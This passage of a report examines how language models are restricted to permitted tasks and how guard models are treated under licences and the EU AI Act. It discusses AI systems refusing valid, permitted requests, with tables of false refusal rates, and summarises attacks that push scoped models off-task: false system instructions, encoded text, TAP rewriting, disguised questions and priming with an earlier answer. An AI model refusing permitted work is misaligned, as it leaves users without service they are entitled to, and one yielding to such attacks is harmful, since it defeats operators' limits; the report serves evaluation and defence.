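In their main test of several tasks at once, Yunis and colleagues restricted Mistral-7B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, the model was meant to accept classification and generation tasks (sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, summarising, text completion, story writing and dialogue) and reject mathematics problems and program execution, in which it works out the result of a described function. The second swapped the accepted and rejected tasks. Both used Alpaca instructions and general question answering as the unseen requests.

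The table gives the percentage of requests refused:

| Method | First scope, unseen | First scope, valid | Second scope, unseen | Second scope, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning | 28 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| DPO | 54 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54 | 7 | 64 | 26 |
| Circuit breakers | 79 | 10 | 96 | 16 |
| Probe | 91 | 19 | 93 | 4 |

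All the trained methods refused at least 95% of new requests from the categories in the reject set. They differed much more on unseen categories. In the first scope, fine-tuning did worse on these unseen categories than the system prompt alone, even though the fine-tuned model had the same prompt.

Fine-tuning made the model better at its permitted tasks. In the first scope, its answers had an average quality score of 0.46, compared with 0.25 for both the system prompt and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers wrongly refused as many valid requests as the system prompt did, because they preserve how the model already handles valid requests, including its mistakes.

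The percentages are rough because each average for unseen requests covers only two categories. Alpaca probably contains some requests for summaries and stories, which the first scope permits, so even a perfect model might refuse less than 100% of Alpaca requests.

### Why varied examples change the ranking

The reject set for the first scope was narrow because both of its categories were requests for a calculated result. A model can fit this training data by learning to refuse calculations, without learning what its own tasks are, and that rule doesn't cover a biology question. Adding recipes, poems and trivia to the reject set removes this shortcut, because those requests have little in common except that they are off-topic.

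Yunis and colleagues scoped models to sentiment analysis and increased the number of categories in the reject set. Circuit breakers handled unseen requests better than fine-tuning when the set had few categories, but fine-tuning did much better when it had many. They suggest that circuit breakers work less well with varied requests because the training has to push the activations of many different kinds of request away from their original directions at once.

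The ranking doesn't always reverse. In the second scope, where the reject set had six categories, circuit breakers still refused 96% of unseen requests, while fine-tuning refused 52%. So the sentiment analysis result may depend on the model having a single, narrow task to accept.

Yunis and colleagues nevertheless recommend fine-tuning or a probe as the default, since varied off-topic requests are easy to collect. Circuit breakers are also hard to tune, because a small change in the number of training steps could sharply change the results, and the best layers to target varied between models. However, probes worked poorly on the smaller models in a comparison of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. This could matter for guard models, because many of them are small.

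The amount of data mattered less than its variety. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. Models could learn quite fine distinctions, such as summarising news but refusing to summarise anything else. Most methods handled this well when the reject set included other kinds of summary. Without those examples, circuit breakers and probes still did well, but fine-tuning alone did not.

### Attacks on scoped models

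In the appendix to the 2024 version, Yunis and colleagues tested whether users could get scoped models to answer off-topic requests. The attacker could write only the user's message or earlier turns of the conversation and had no access to the weights. The seven attacks included false system instructions, an earlier exchange about a valid task, encoded text, and TAP, in which a second language model rewrites a request until it succeeds.

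System prompts and fine-tuning resisted these attacks poorly, and DPO also failed often. Circuit breakers did better, both alone and after fine-tuning. Probes also resisted the attacks well, but again tended to refuse valid requests. Yunis and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is "even close to perfect". Encoded text appeared to get past all of them, but the models' replies were mostly generic or unreadable, so an attacker would have gained little.

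The models' activations suggest that circuit breakers held up better because they changed how the model represented the whole text, while fine-tuning and DPO changed only how it represented the last few tokens of a request. An attacker who alters the end of a message may therefore avoid the effect of fine-tuning more easily.

Circuit breakers did much better at their original task of blocking harmful requests. Zou and colleagues used them to reduce the average success rate of such requests, with and without attacks, from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Yunis and colleagues suspect that the boundary between relevant and irrelevant requests is harder to learn than the one between safe and unsafe requests. In separate work on scoping, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues also found that models with circuit breakers struggle to reject out-of-scope requests.

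The probe results may be too optimistic because the attacks weren't designed against probes. Zou and colleagues caution that their own probes for harmful text have the same limitation. An adaptive attack roughly halved the detection rate of LADE, the defence based on token probabilities, and a similar attack might weaken a probe as much. The TAP results are also imprecise because Yunis and colleagues could run only ten prompts per category.

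### The cost of refusing valid requests

A high refusal rate on off-topic requests can still be a bad bargain if most users ask valid questions. Suppose an assistant with the first scope receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are off-topic in ways that the training didn't cover. At the rates in the table, the operator would see roughly this:

| Method | Valid requests refused | Off-topic requests answered |
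|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 950 | 290 |
| Fine-tuning | 95 | 360 |
| DPO | 95 | 230 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 665 | 230 |
| Circuit breakers | 950 | 105 |
| Probe | 1,805 | 45 |

Using a probe instead of fine-tuning would block 315 more off-topic answers but reject 1,710 more valid requests. A shop would probably rather answer a few physics questions than reject that many valid requests. An operator whose assistant can issue refunds or read medical records might accept the extra refusals, though a probe that rejects a fifth of valid requests would be hard to use even there.

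DPO has the best balance in this table, but its answer quality in the first scope was 0.21, less than half that of fine-tuning. The probe's false refusal rate depends heavily on the tasks, and in the second scope it refused only 4% of valid requests. An operator could presumably reduce false refusals by raising the probe's threshold, as with a guard model's score, but that would let more off-topic requests through.

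### IBM's summarisation adapter

IBM's Adversarial Scoping adapter, part of its 2025 security library for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, restricts the model to summarising. IBM trained the adapter on news articles, abstracts and Amazon food reviews, and also trained it to reject harmful requests. The adapter should therefore make the model refuse to summarise a harmful text.

A model limited only by task might summarize a bomb-making manual, because the request is for a summary. The added restriction addresses this gap, but it also hinders some legitimate users, such as a moderator who needs a short summary of an extremist pamphlet.

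IBM's overview of the library contains no test results for the adapter and doesn't mention harmless off-topic requests in the adapter's training data. If IBM left such requests out, the adapter may answer them, because fine-tuned models in the experiments by Yunis and colleagues often answered kinds of request that their reject set didn't cover. An operator could test this by sending the adapter a few hundred recipe requests, riddles and coding questions and counting the refusals.

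### How well system prompts hold

Most companies write a system prompt for each product and rely on the model to follow it, rather than training a separate model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 imaginary assistants, including one for banking questions and one for booking travel. Each system prompt describes the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, defences against manipulation and a standard refusal.

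Every assistant received 50 valid questions per language and 3,351 off-topic ones, in English, Chinese and Hindi. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and law. Lei and colleagues then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each question as a routine task for the assistant, so an anatomy question might look like part of a bank's paperwork.

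The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of valid questions accepted (A) and the average share of plain and disguised off-topic questions refused (R):

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of valid questions and refused 98.38% of the plain off-topic ones and 63.35% of the disguised ones. R is therefore 80.87 and the score is 89.0. The table gives English results for a selection of models, in percent:

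| Model | Valid accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
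| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

The best two closed models nearly always kept to their system prompts, so a prompt can be a fairly strong limit. But the open models, the ones people turn into guards and adapters, mostly answered the disguised questions. They include gpt-oss-120b, the base model of OpenAI's larger safeguard model. However, Lei and colleagues also got two closed models, Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5, to answer off-topic coding requests with a further disguise that they don't describe in detail.

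The overall score can hide how often a model refuses valid requests. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-3 235B have almost the same score, but GPT-4o mini refused 35% of valid questions and Qwen-3 only 1%. An operator choosing between them should compare the separate columns.

Rewriting may have changed some of the disguised questions. Lei and colleagues report that about 99% kept the same answer, but in another check, five models gave the same answer to the original and the banking version only 73% to 77% of the time. The disguise may have confused the models, but some questions could have lost information. Lost information would hardly explain why Llama 3.3 refused only 4%.

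A longer system prompt helped with plain questions. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of them with only the prompt's first section and 71% with all eight. Its refusal rate for disguised questions rose only from 0.2% to 4%. Mistral improved much more, from 7% to 77%, but its acceptance of valid questions fell from 91% to 72%.

Answering one disguised question can also make a model more likely to answer the next. Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 69% of disguised questions in a fresh conversation but under 3% after it had answered one. An operator could limit this effect by starting a new conversation for each request, where the product allows it.

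Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to accept off-topic questions, but their results are mixed. With reasoning, the share of disguised questions refused fell from 17% to 4% for Qwen-3 32B but rose from 24% to 93% for the 30-billion-parameter model. Alibaba released that model in separate versions with and without reasoning, so differences in training may matter more than reasoning itself.

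No OffTopicEval results appear to have been published for models released in 2026, so newer models may follow their prompts better than these scores suggest.

### Two prompt-based fixes

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short instructions after each user message. P-ground tells the model to set the preceding text aside and return to the system prompt. Q-ground tells it to first reduce the user's request to its simplest form, which should remove the disguise. Both require the model to state whether it will respond before responding.

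Each cell in the table gives the percentage of valid questions accepted, then the percentage of disguised questions refused:

| Model | No fix | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1 / 63.4 | 98.4 / 74.5 | 98.2 / 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 / 37.3 | 81.9 / 70.6 | 56.6 / 93.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 4.2 | 91.4 / 37.1 | 98.3 / 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 / 24.0 | 88.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 96.8 |
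| Phi-4 | 95.1 / 27.8 | 90.8 / 75.1 | 84.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 / 18.2 | 92.7 / 19.5 | 37.1 / 69.3 |

P-ground, a single added instruction, raised Llama 3.3's overall score by 41 points with almost no increase in refusals of valid requests. But it made Gemma-3 and Gemini Flash-Lite refuse a large share of valid questions too, and their overall scores fell. In Hindi, Mistral's acceptance of valid questions dropped from 67% to 19%. Operators therefore have to test the instruction on the model they use and in every language their customers use.

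Part of the gain may come from making the model decide before it answers, rather than from reminding it of the system prompt, but Lei and colleagues don't report testing that requirement alone. The disguises also weren't designed to defeat either fix, so an attacker who knew about the fixes might succeed more often.

Lei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, with poor results. They trained two models on 2,000 questions from ten assistants, and Qwen-3 4B's score fell from 50.9 to 8.9 because it almost entirely stopped refusing off-topic questions. This seems to contradict the IBM results, but Yunis and colleagues trained each model for one fixed scope. Lei and colleagues wanted a model that could apply whatever scope a system prompt described, which is harder to learn from only ten scopes.

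### Whether scoping would help a guard model

Nobody appears to have published a test of scoping on a guard model. In the closest experiment, Yunis and colleagues made toxic comment detection one of six permitted tasks, but they used a general chatbot, and their results don't separate that task from the others.

A guard must accept harmful text in order to judge it, so a developer would have to base the limit on the form of the request rather than its subject. The accept set for Granite Guardian could contain harmful and harmless messages inside IBM's template, each with its correct verdict. The reject set could contain the same messages without the template, along with a wide variety of ordinary chat requests, all answered with a fixed refusal.

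Such training might prevent the chatty replies that Young observed, and it would protect someone who innocently used a guard as a chatbot. It could also create errors, because a guard that wrongly refused a valid input would return no verdict.

Scoping would do little against attacks that aim for a wrong verdict, because a guard that wrongly outputs "safe" is still performing its permitted task. Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers don't protect a classifier's labels, because no label is harmful in itself.

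An operator who reads only the probabilities of a guard's verdict words already keeps its other output from reaching users, without retraining. Scoping would add more where people have to read what the model writes, as with Granite Guardian's reasoning or IBM's correction adapters. Scoping would be a weak barrier to deliberate misuse of downloaded weights, because a user can delete a probe or an adapter, and Delcourt and colleagues note that people can often manipulate fine-tuned models into recovering harmful knowledge from the original model.

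## What licences and the EU AI Act make of an intended-use statement

People who download a model can remove the limits its developer built in, and the law mostly won't hold them to the intended-use statement either, because the statement is usually separate from the licence that gives them their rights. The EU AI Act does give the statement some legal weight, because the Act relies partly on a developer's own documents to decide what a system is for. But most of the duties that depend on this don't apply until December 2027.

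### What three licences allow

IBM releases Granite Guardian under Apache 2.0 "for research and commercial use". This standard licence gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, change and distribute the model. Its conditions mainly concern redistribution, such as including the licence and marking changed files. None limits what people use the model for. IBM's rule that the models "must only be used" for yes-or-no scoring is in the documentation, which users don't have to accept to get the weights. IBM could argue that the rule forms a second contract, but it would have to explain why it chose a licence without that rule.

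OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 too, along with its short usage policy for the gpt-oss models. Under the policy, users agree to "comply with all applicable law", which they were already required to do. The policy doesn't include OpenAI's advice against using the guards as chatbots. OpenAI could perhaps claim breach of contract against someone who used a guard illegally, but it would struggle to withdraw rights it had granted irrevocably.

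Meta's custom licence for Llama Guard includes an acceptable use policy. If a user breaks the policy, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model. The policy bans many harmful uses, including unlawful discrimination in employment and credit. It doesn't require people to use Llama Guard as a classifier, so using it to write poetry falls outside the intended use but doesn't break the policy.

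| Guard model | Operative words | What the developer could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | "perpetual", "irrevocable" | Licence notices and trademarks |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | "comply with all applicable law" | Perhaps the promise to obey the law |
| Llama Guard | "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy" | The listed bans, by ending the licence |

Even Meta can act on a breach only after finding out about it, which is difficult when someone runs the model on private computers. The terms can also depend on where a user gets the model. For example, NVIDIA hosts a copy of Llama Guard 4 under its own trial terms and model licence, and lists Meta's licence as additional information.

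### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and safety components

The AI Act places its main duties on the provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that uses a system in its work is a deployer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These are regulated products such as medical devices and the safety components of those products (Annex I), and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment (Annex III).

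Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". That information includes instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). A sentence in a model card can therefore help determine a system's legal purpose even if no user agreed to it.

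The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, would treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

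Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term covers honest mistakes as well as malice. Forgetting to use Granite Guardian's template is an obvious example, because IBM warns about that mistake.

A guard model might also seem to meet the definition of a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this definition in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The first test depends on the provider's stated purpose, but the second applies whatever the documentation contains.

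A guard that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting customers would probably fail both tests, while one that blocks dangerous doses in medical software could pass them. The medical guard would still be high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the software also needed a safety assessment by an outside body. If the software's manufacturer sold the guard with the software under its own name, Article 25(3) would make the manufacturer the guard's provider.

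### The duties, and when they apply

The provider of a high-risk system has three duties that correspond closely to the contents of an intended-use statement:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider has to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and deal with what remains through other controls and information for users.
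- **Instructions for use (Article 13).** These have to give the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks.
- **Robustness (Article 15).** The system has to resist outsiders' attempts to change its use or outputs, including with adversarial inputs, to a degree that suits the risks.

IBM's warning that adversarial attacks may cause harmful output would not meet these duties by itself, because it gives no test result and reduces no risk. IBM doesn't currently have to meet them. Most guard models aren't high-risk, and the duties haven't started to apply. The AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, an official page that includes the Omnibus changes, gives these dates:

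| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

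The high-risk rules for Annex III were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Under Article 5(1a), the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 already stops a company from offering a system that can predictably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical modification, unless it has adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, so a statement that users must not make such images is unlikely to be enough.

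Text guards don't generate images, so the ban hardly affects their developers directly. But the European Parliament and Council list content classification and "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, so an image service may use a guard model to comply. The service must also consider foreseeable ways to bypass its safeguards. Published attacks on a guard, such as those on Llama Guard, would make it harder to argue that a similar attack was unforeseeable.

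### When a user becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1) (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), another company can take over the provider's role by changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, even if the weights and code stay the same. It can also take over the role by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects either compliance or the assessed purpose.

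The second rule could apply to routine work on guards. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists replacing guardrails and changing safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks. Suppose the operator of a recruitment system lowers its guard's threshold after too many misses. If the original assessment covered only the old threshold, the operator might need a new assessment. A provider can reduce this problem by assessing a range of thresholds from the start.

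When the role passes to a new provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. Since the Omnibus, this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access for testing. An original provider that fails to cooperate can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But it does not have to provide any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

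Open-source developers have further exemptions. Article 2(12) leaves free and open-source systems outside the Act unless someone offers them as high-risk or they fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules. Article 25(4) requires component suppliers to have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, but exempts public, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. Apache 2.0 clearly qualifies as open source. Meta's licence probably doesn't, because it restricts use and requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission. Meta, which has the most enforceable limits on use of the three developers, is therefore the least likely to benefit from these exemptions.

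A guard model could count as a general-purpose model whatever its card contains. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by risk but general-purpose models by capability. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM reports 5.66 × 10²³ calculations for Granite 3.0 8B, the base model of the first Granite Guardian.

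The base model therefore exceeds the threshold, but the Commission also excludes models that can do only narrow tasks well. Granite Guardian may qualify for that exclusion. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its guards qualify, because its own tests showed that they match their base models on exam questions in 14 languages.

### A bank ranks job applicants

Suppose a German bank receives 400 applications for a job in its lending department. It downloads Granite Guardian, places each CV in the official template, and adds the custom criterion "The applicant has led a team that assessed loans." It ranks the applicants by the score the model gives to "yes", and a recruiter reads only the top 20.

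Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so this CV-scoring system is high-risk. The recruiter's involvement probably doesn't change that. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance focuses on how much a system influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and scoring CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

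Schnurr discusses a nearly identical case, in which a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would become the provider in the same way. If the downloaded weights count only as a model and not yet as a system, the bank is simply the provider of a new system that it built itself. The duties fall as follows:

| Duty | Who has it |
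|---|---|
| Managing risks, writing instructions, testing accuracy and robustness (Articles 9, 13 and 15) | The bank, as provider |
| Assessing whether the system complies with the Act (Article 43) | The bank, as provider |
| Overseeing the system and informing applicants (Article 26) | The bank, as deployer |
| Helping the new provider (Article 25) | IBM in principle, but probably exempt as an open-source developer |

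The bank is the provider whether or not it follows IBM's "must only be used" rule. It does follow the rule here, because it reads a yes-or-no score from the official template, and IBM allows custom criteria. If it had ignored the template, it would have more trouble showing that it had managed a risk IBM had warned it about.

The rule doesn't relieve IBM of the duty to help either, because it doesn't mention high-risk uses. If IBM added a sentence ruling them out, it could refuse to help, but the bank would keep all its duties. The applicants would benefit only if the bank chose another tool because of that sentence.

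IBM could count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's draft guidelines if a regulator decided that it presents Granite Guardian as a general tool for judging any text. This seems unlikely, since IBM's documentation is almost entirely about detecting risks in AI systems. The main reason for doubt is that Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria.

Using gpt-oss-safeguard would put the bank outside the intended use, because OpenAI recommends the model only for safety work, but the bank would have the same duties. With Llama Guard, the bank would also break Meta's policy if the ranking unlawfully discriminated. Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to companies based in the EU. This restriction appears to cover Llama Guard 4, which accepts images, so the bank may have no right to run that model.

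Most of the duties in the table start on 2 December 2027. If the bank introduces the system before then and never significantly changes its design, Article 111(2) exempts the system from the high-risk rules. Replacing Granite Guardian with a later version could end the exemption, but it is still unclear how large a change has to be to do so. In the meantime, the bank has to obey data protection and discrimination law.

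A bank could also come close to falling under these rules while using a guard as its developer intends. Suppose it screens messages in its job application portal for abuse, and the guard wrongly flags a cover letter from someone who worked with victims of violence. If the software silently discards the letter, the guard has in effect filtered a job application. It is unclear whether a court would treat that as the system's intended purpose. The bank can avoid most of the problem by sending flagged applications to a person.

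### Whether the statements inform users or shift liability

Users can reasonably bear much of the responsibility. IBM can't test every criterion people might write, and it has never seen the bank's applicants. The bank chooses how to use the model, knows what harm a mistake would do and can stop using it. An intended-use statement gives the bank information it couldn't easily discover, such as the correct template or the languages in the training data. The AI Act requires such information for high-risk systems, so writing it down is hardly evidence of bad faith.

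Critics can reply that many warnings, like IBM's about harmful output, are too vague to inform anyone. NVIDIA asks developers who use its copy of Llama Guard 4 to ensure it "addresses unforeseen product misuse", which makes them responsible for problems that NVIDIA doesn't identify. Article 25(2) strengthens this criticism, because a developer that knows how its system fails can add one sentence to avoid the duty to share that knowledge with a new provider.

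Error rates, a tested format and a list of unvalidated uses in an intended-use statement help an operator make decisions. A general warning mostly protects the developer, who can argue later that it warned people.

Even that argument can work against the developer, because naming a misuse shows that the developer foresaw it. For a high-risk system, the warning would be strong evidence that the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the provider would have to show how it evaluated and reduced the risk under Article 9. OpenAI's chat tests of its guards are a reasonable example to follow, although the Act didn't require them.

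Leaving misuses out of the documentation wouldn't help developers much under the Act, since the legal test is whether human behaviour was reasonably foreseeable, not whether the provider admitted foreseeing it. For instance, now that Young has published examples of guards answering users, a provider could hardly claim that nobody expected it.

Product liability law also limits what a warning can achieve. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, and according to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds a guard into a commercial product may be easier to sue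 than the guard's developer. The directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and lost data, so an applicant whom the bank's ranking wrongly rejected would usually have to sue the bank under discrimination or data protection law.
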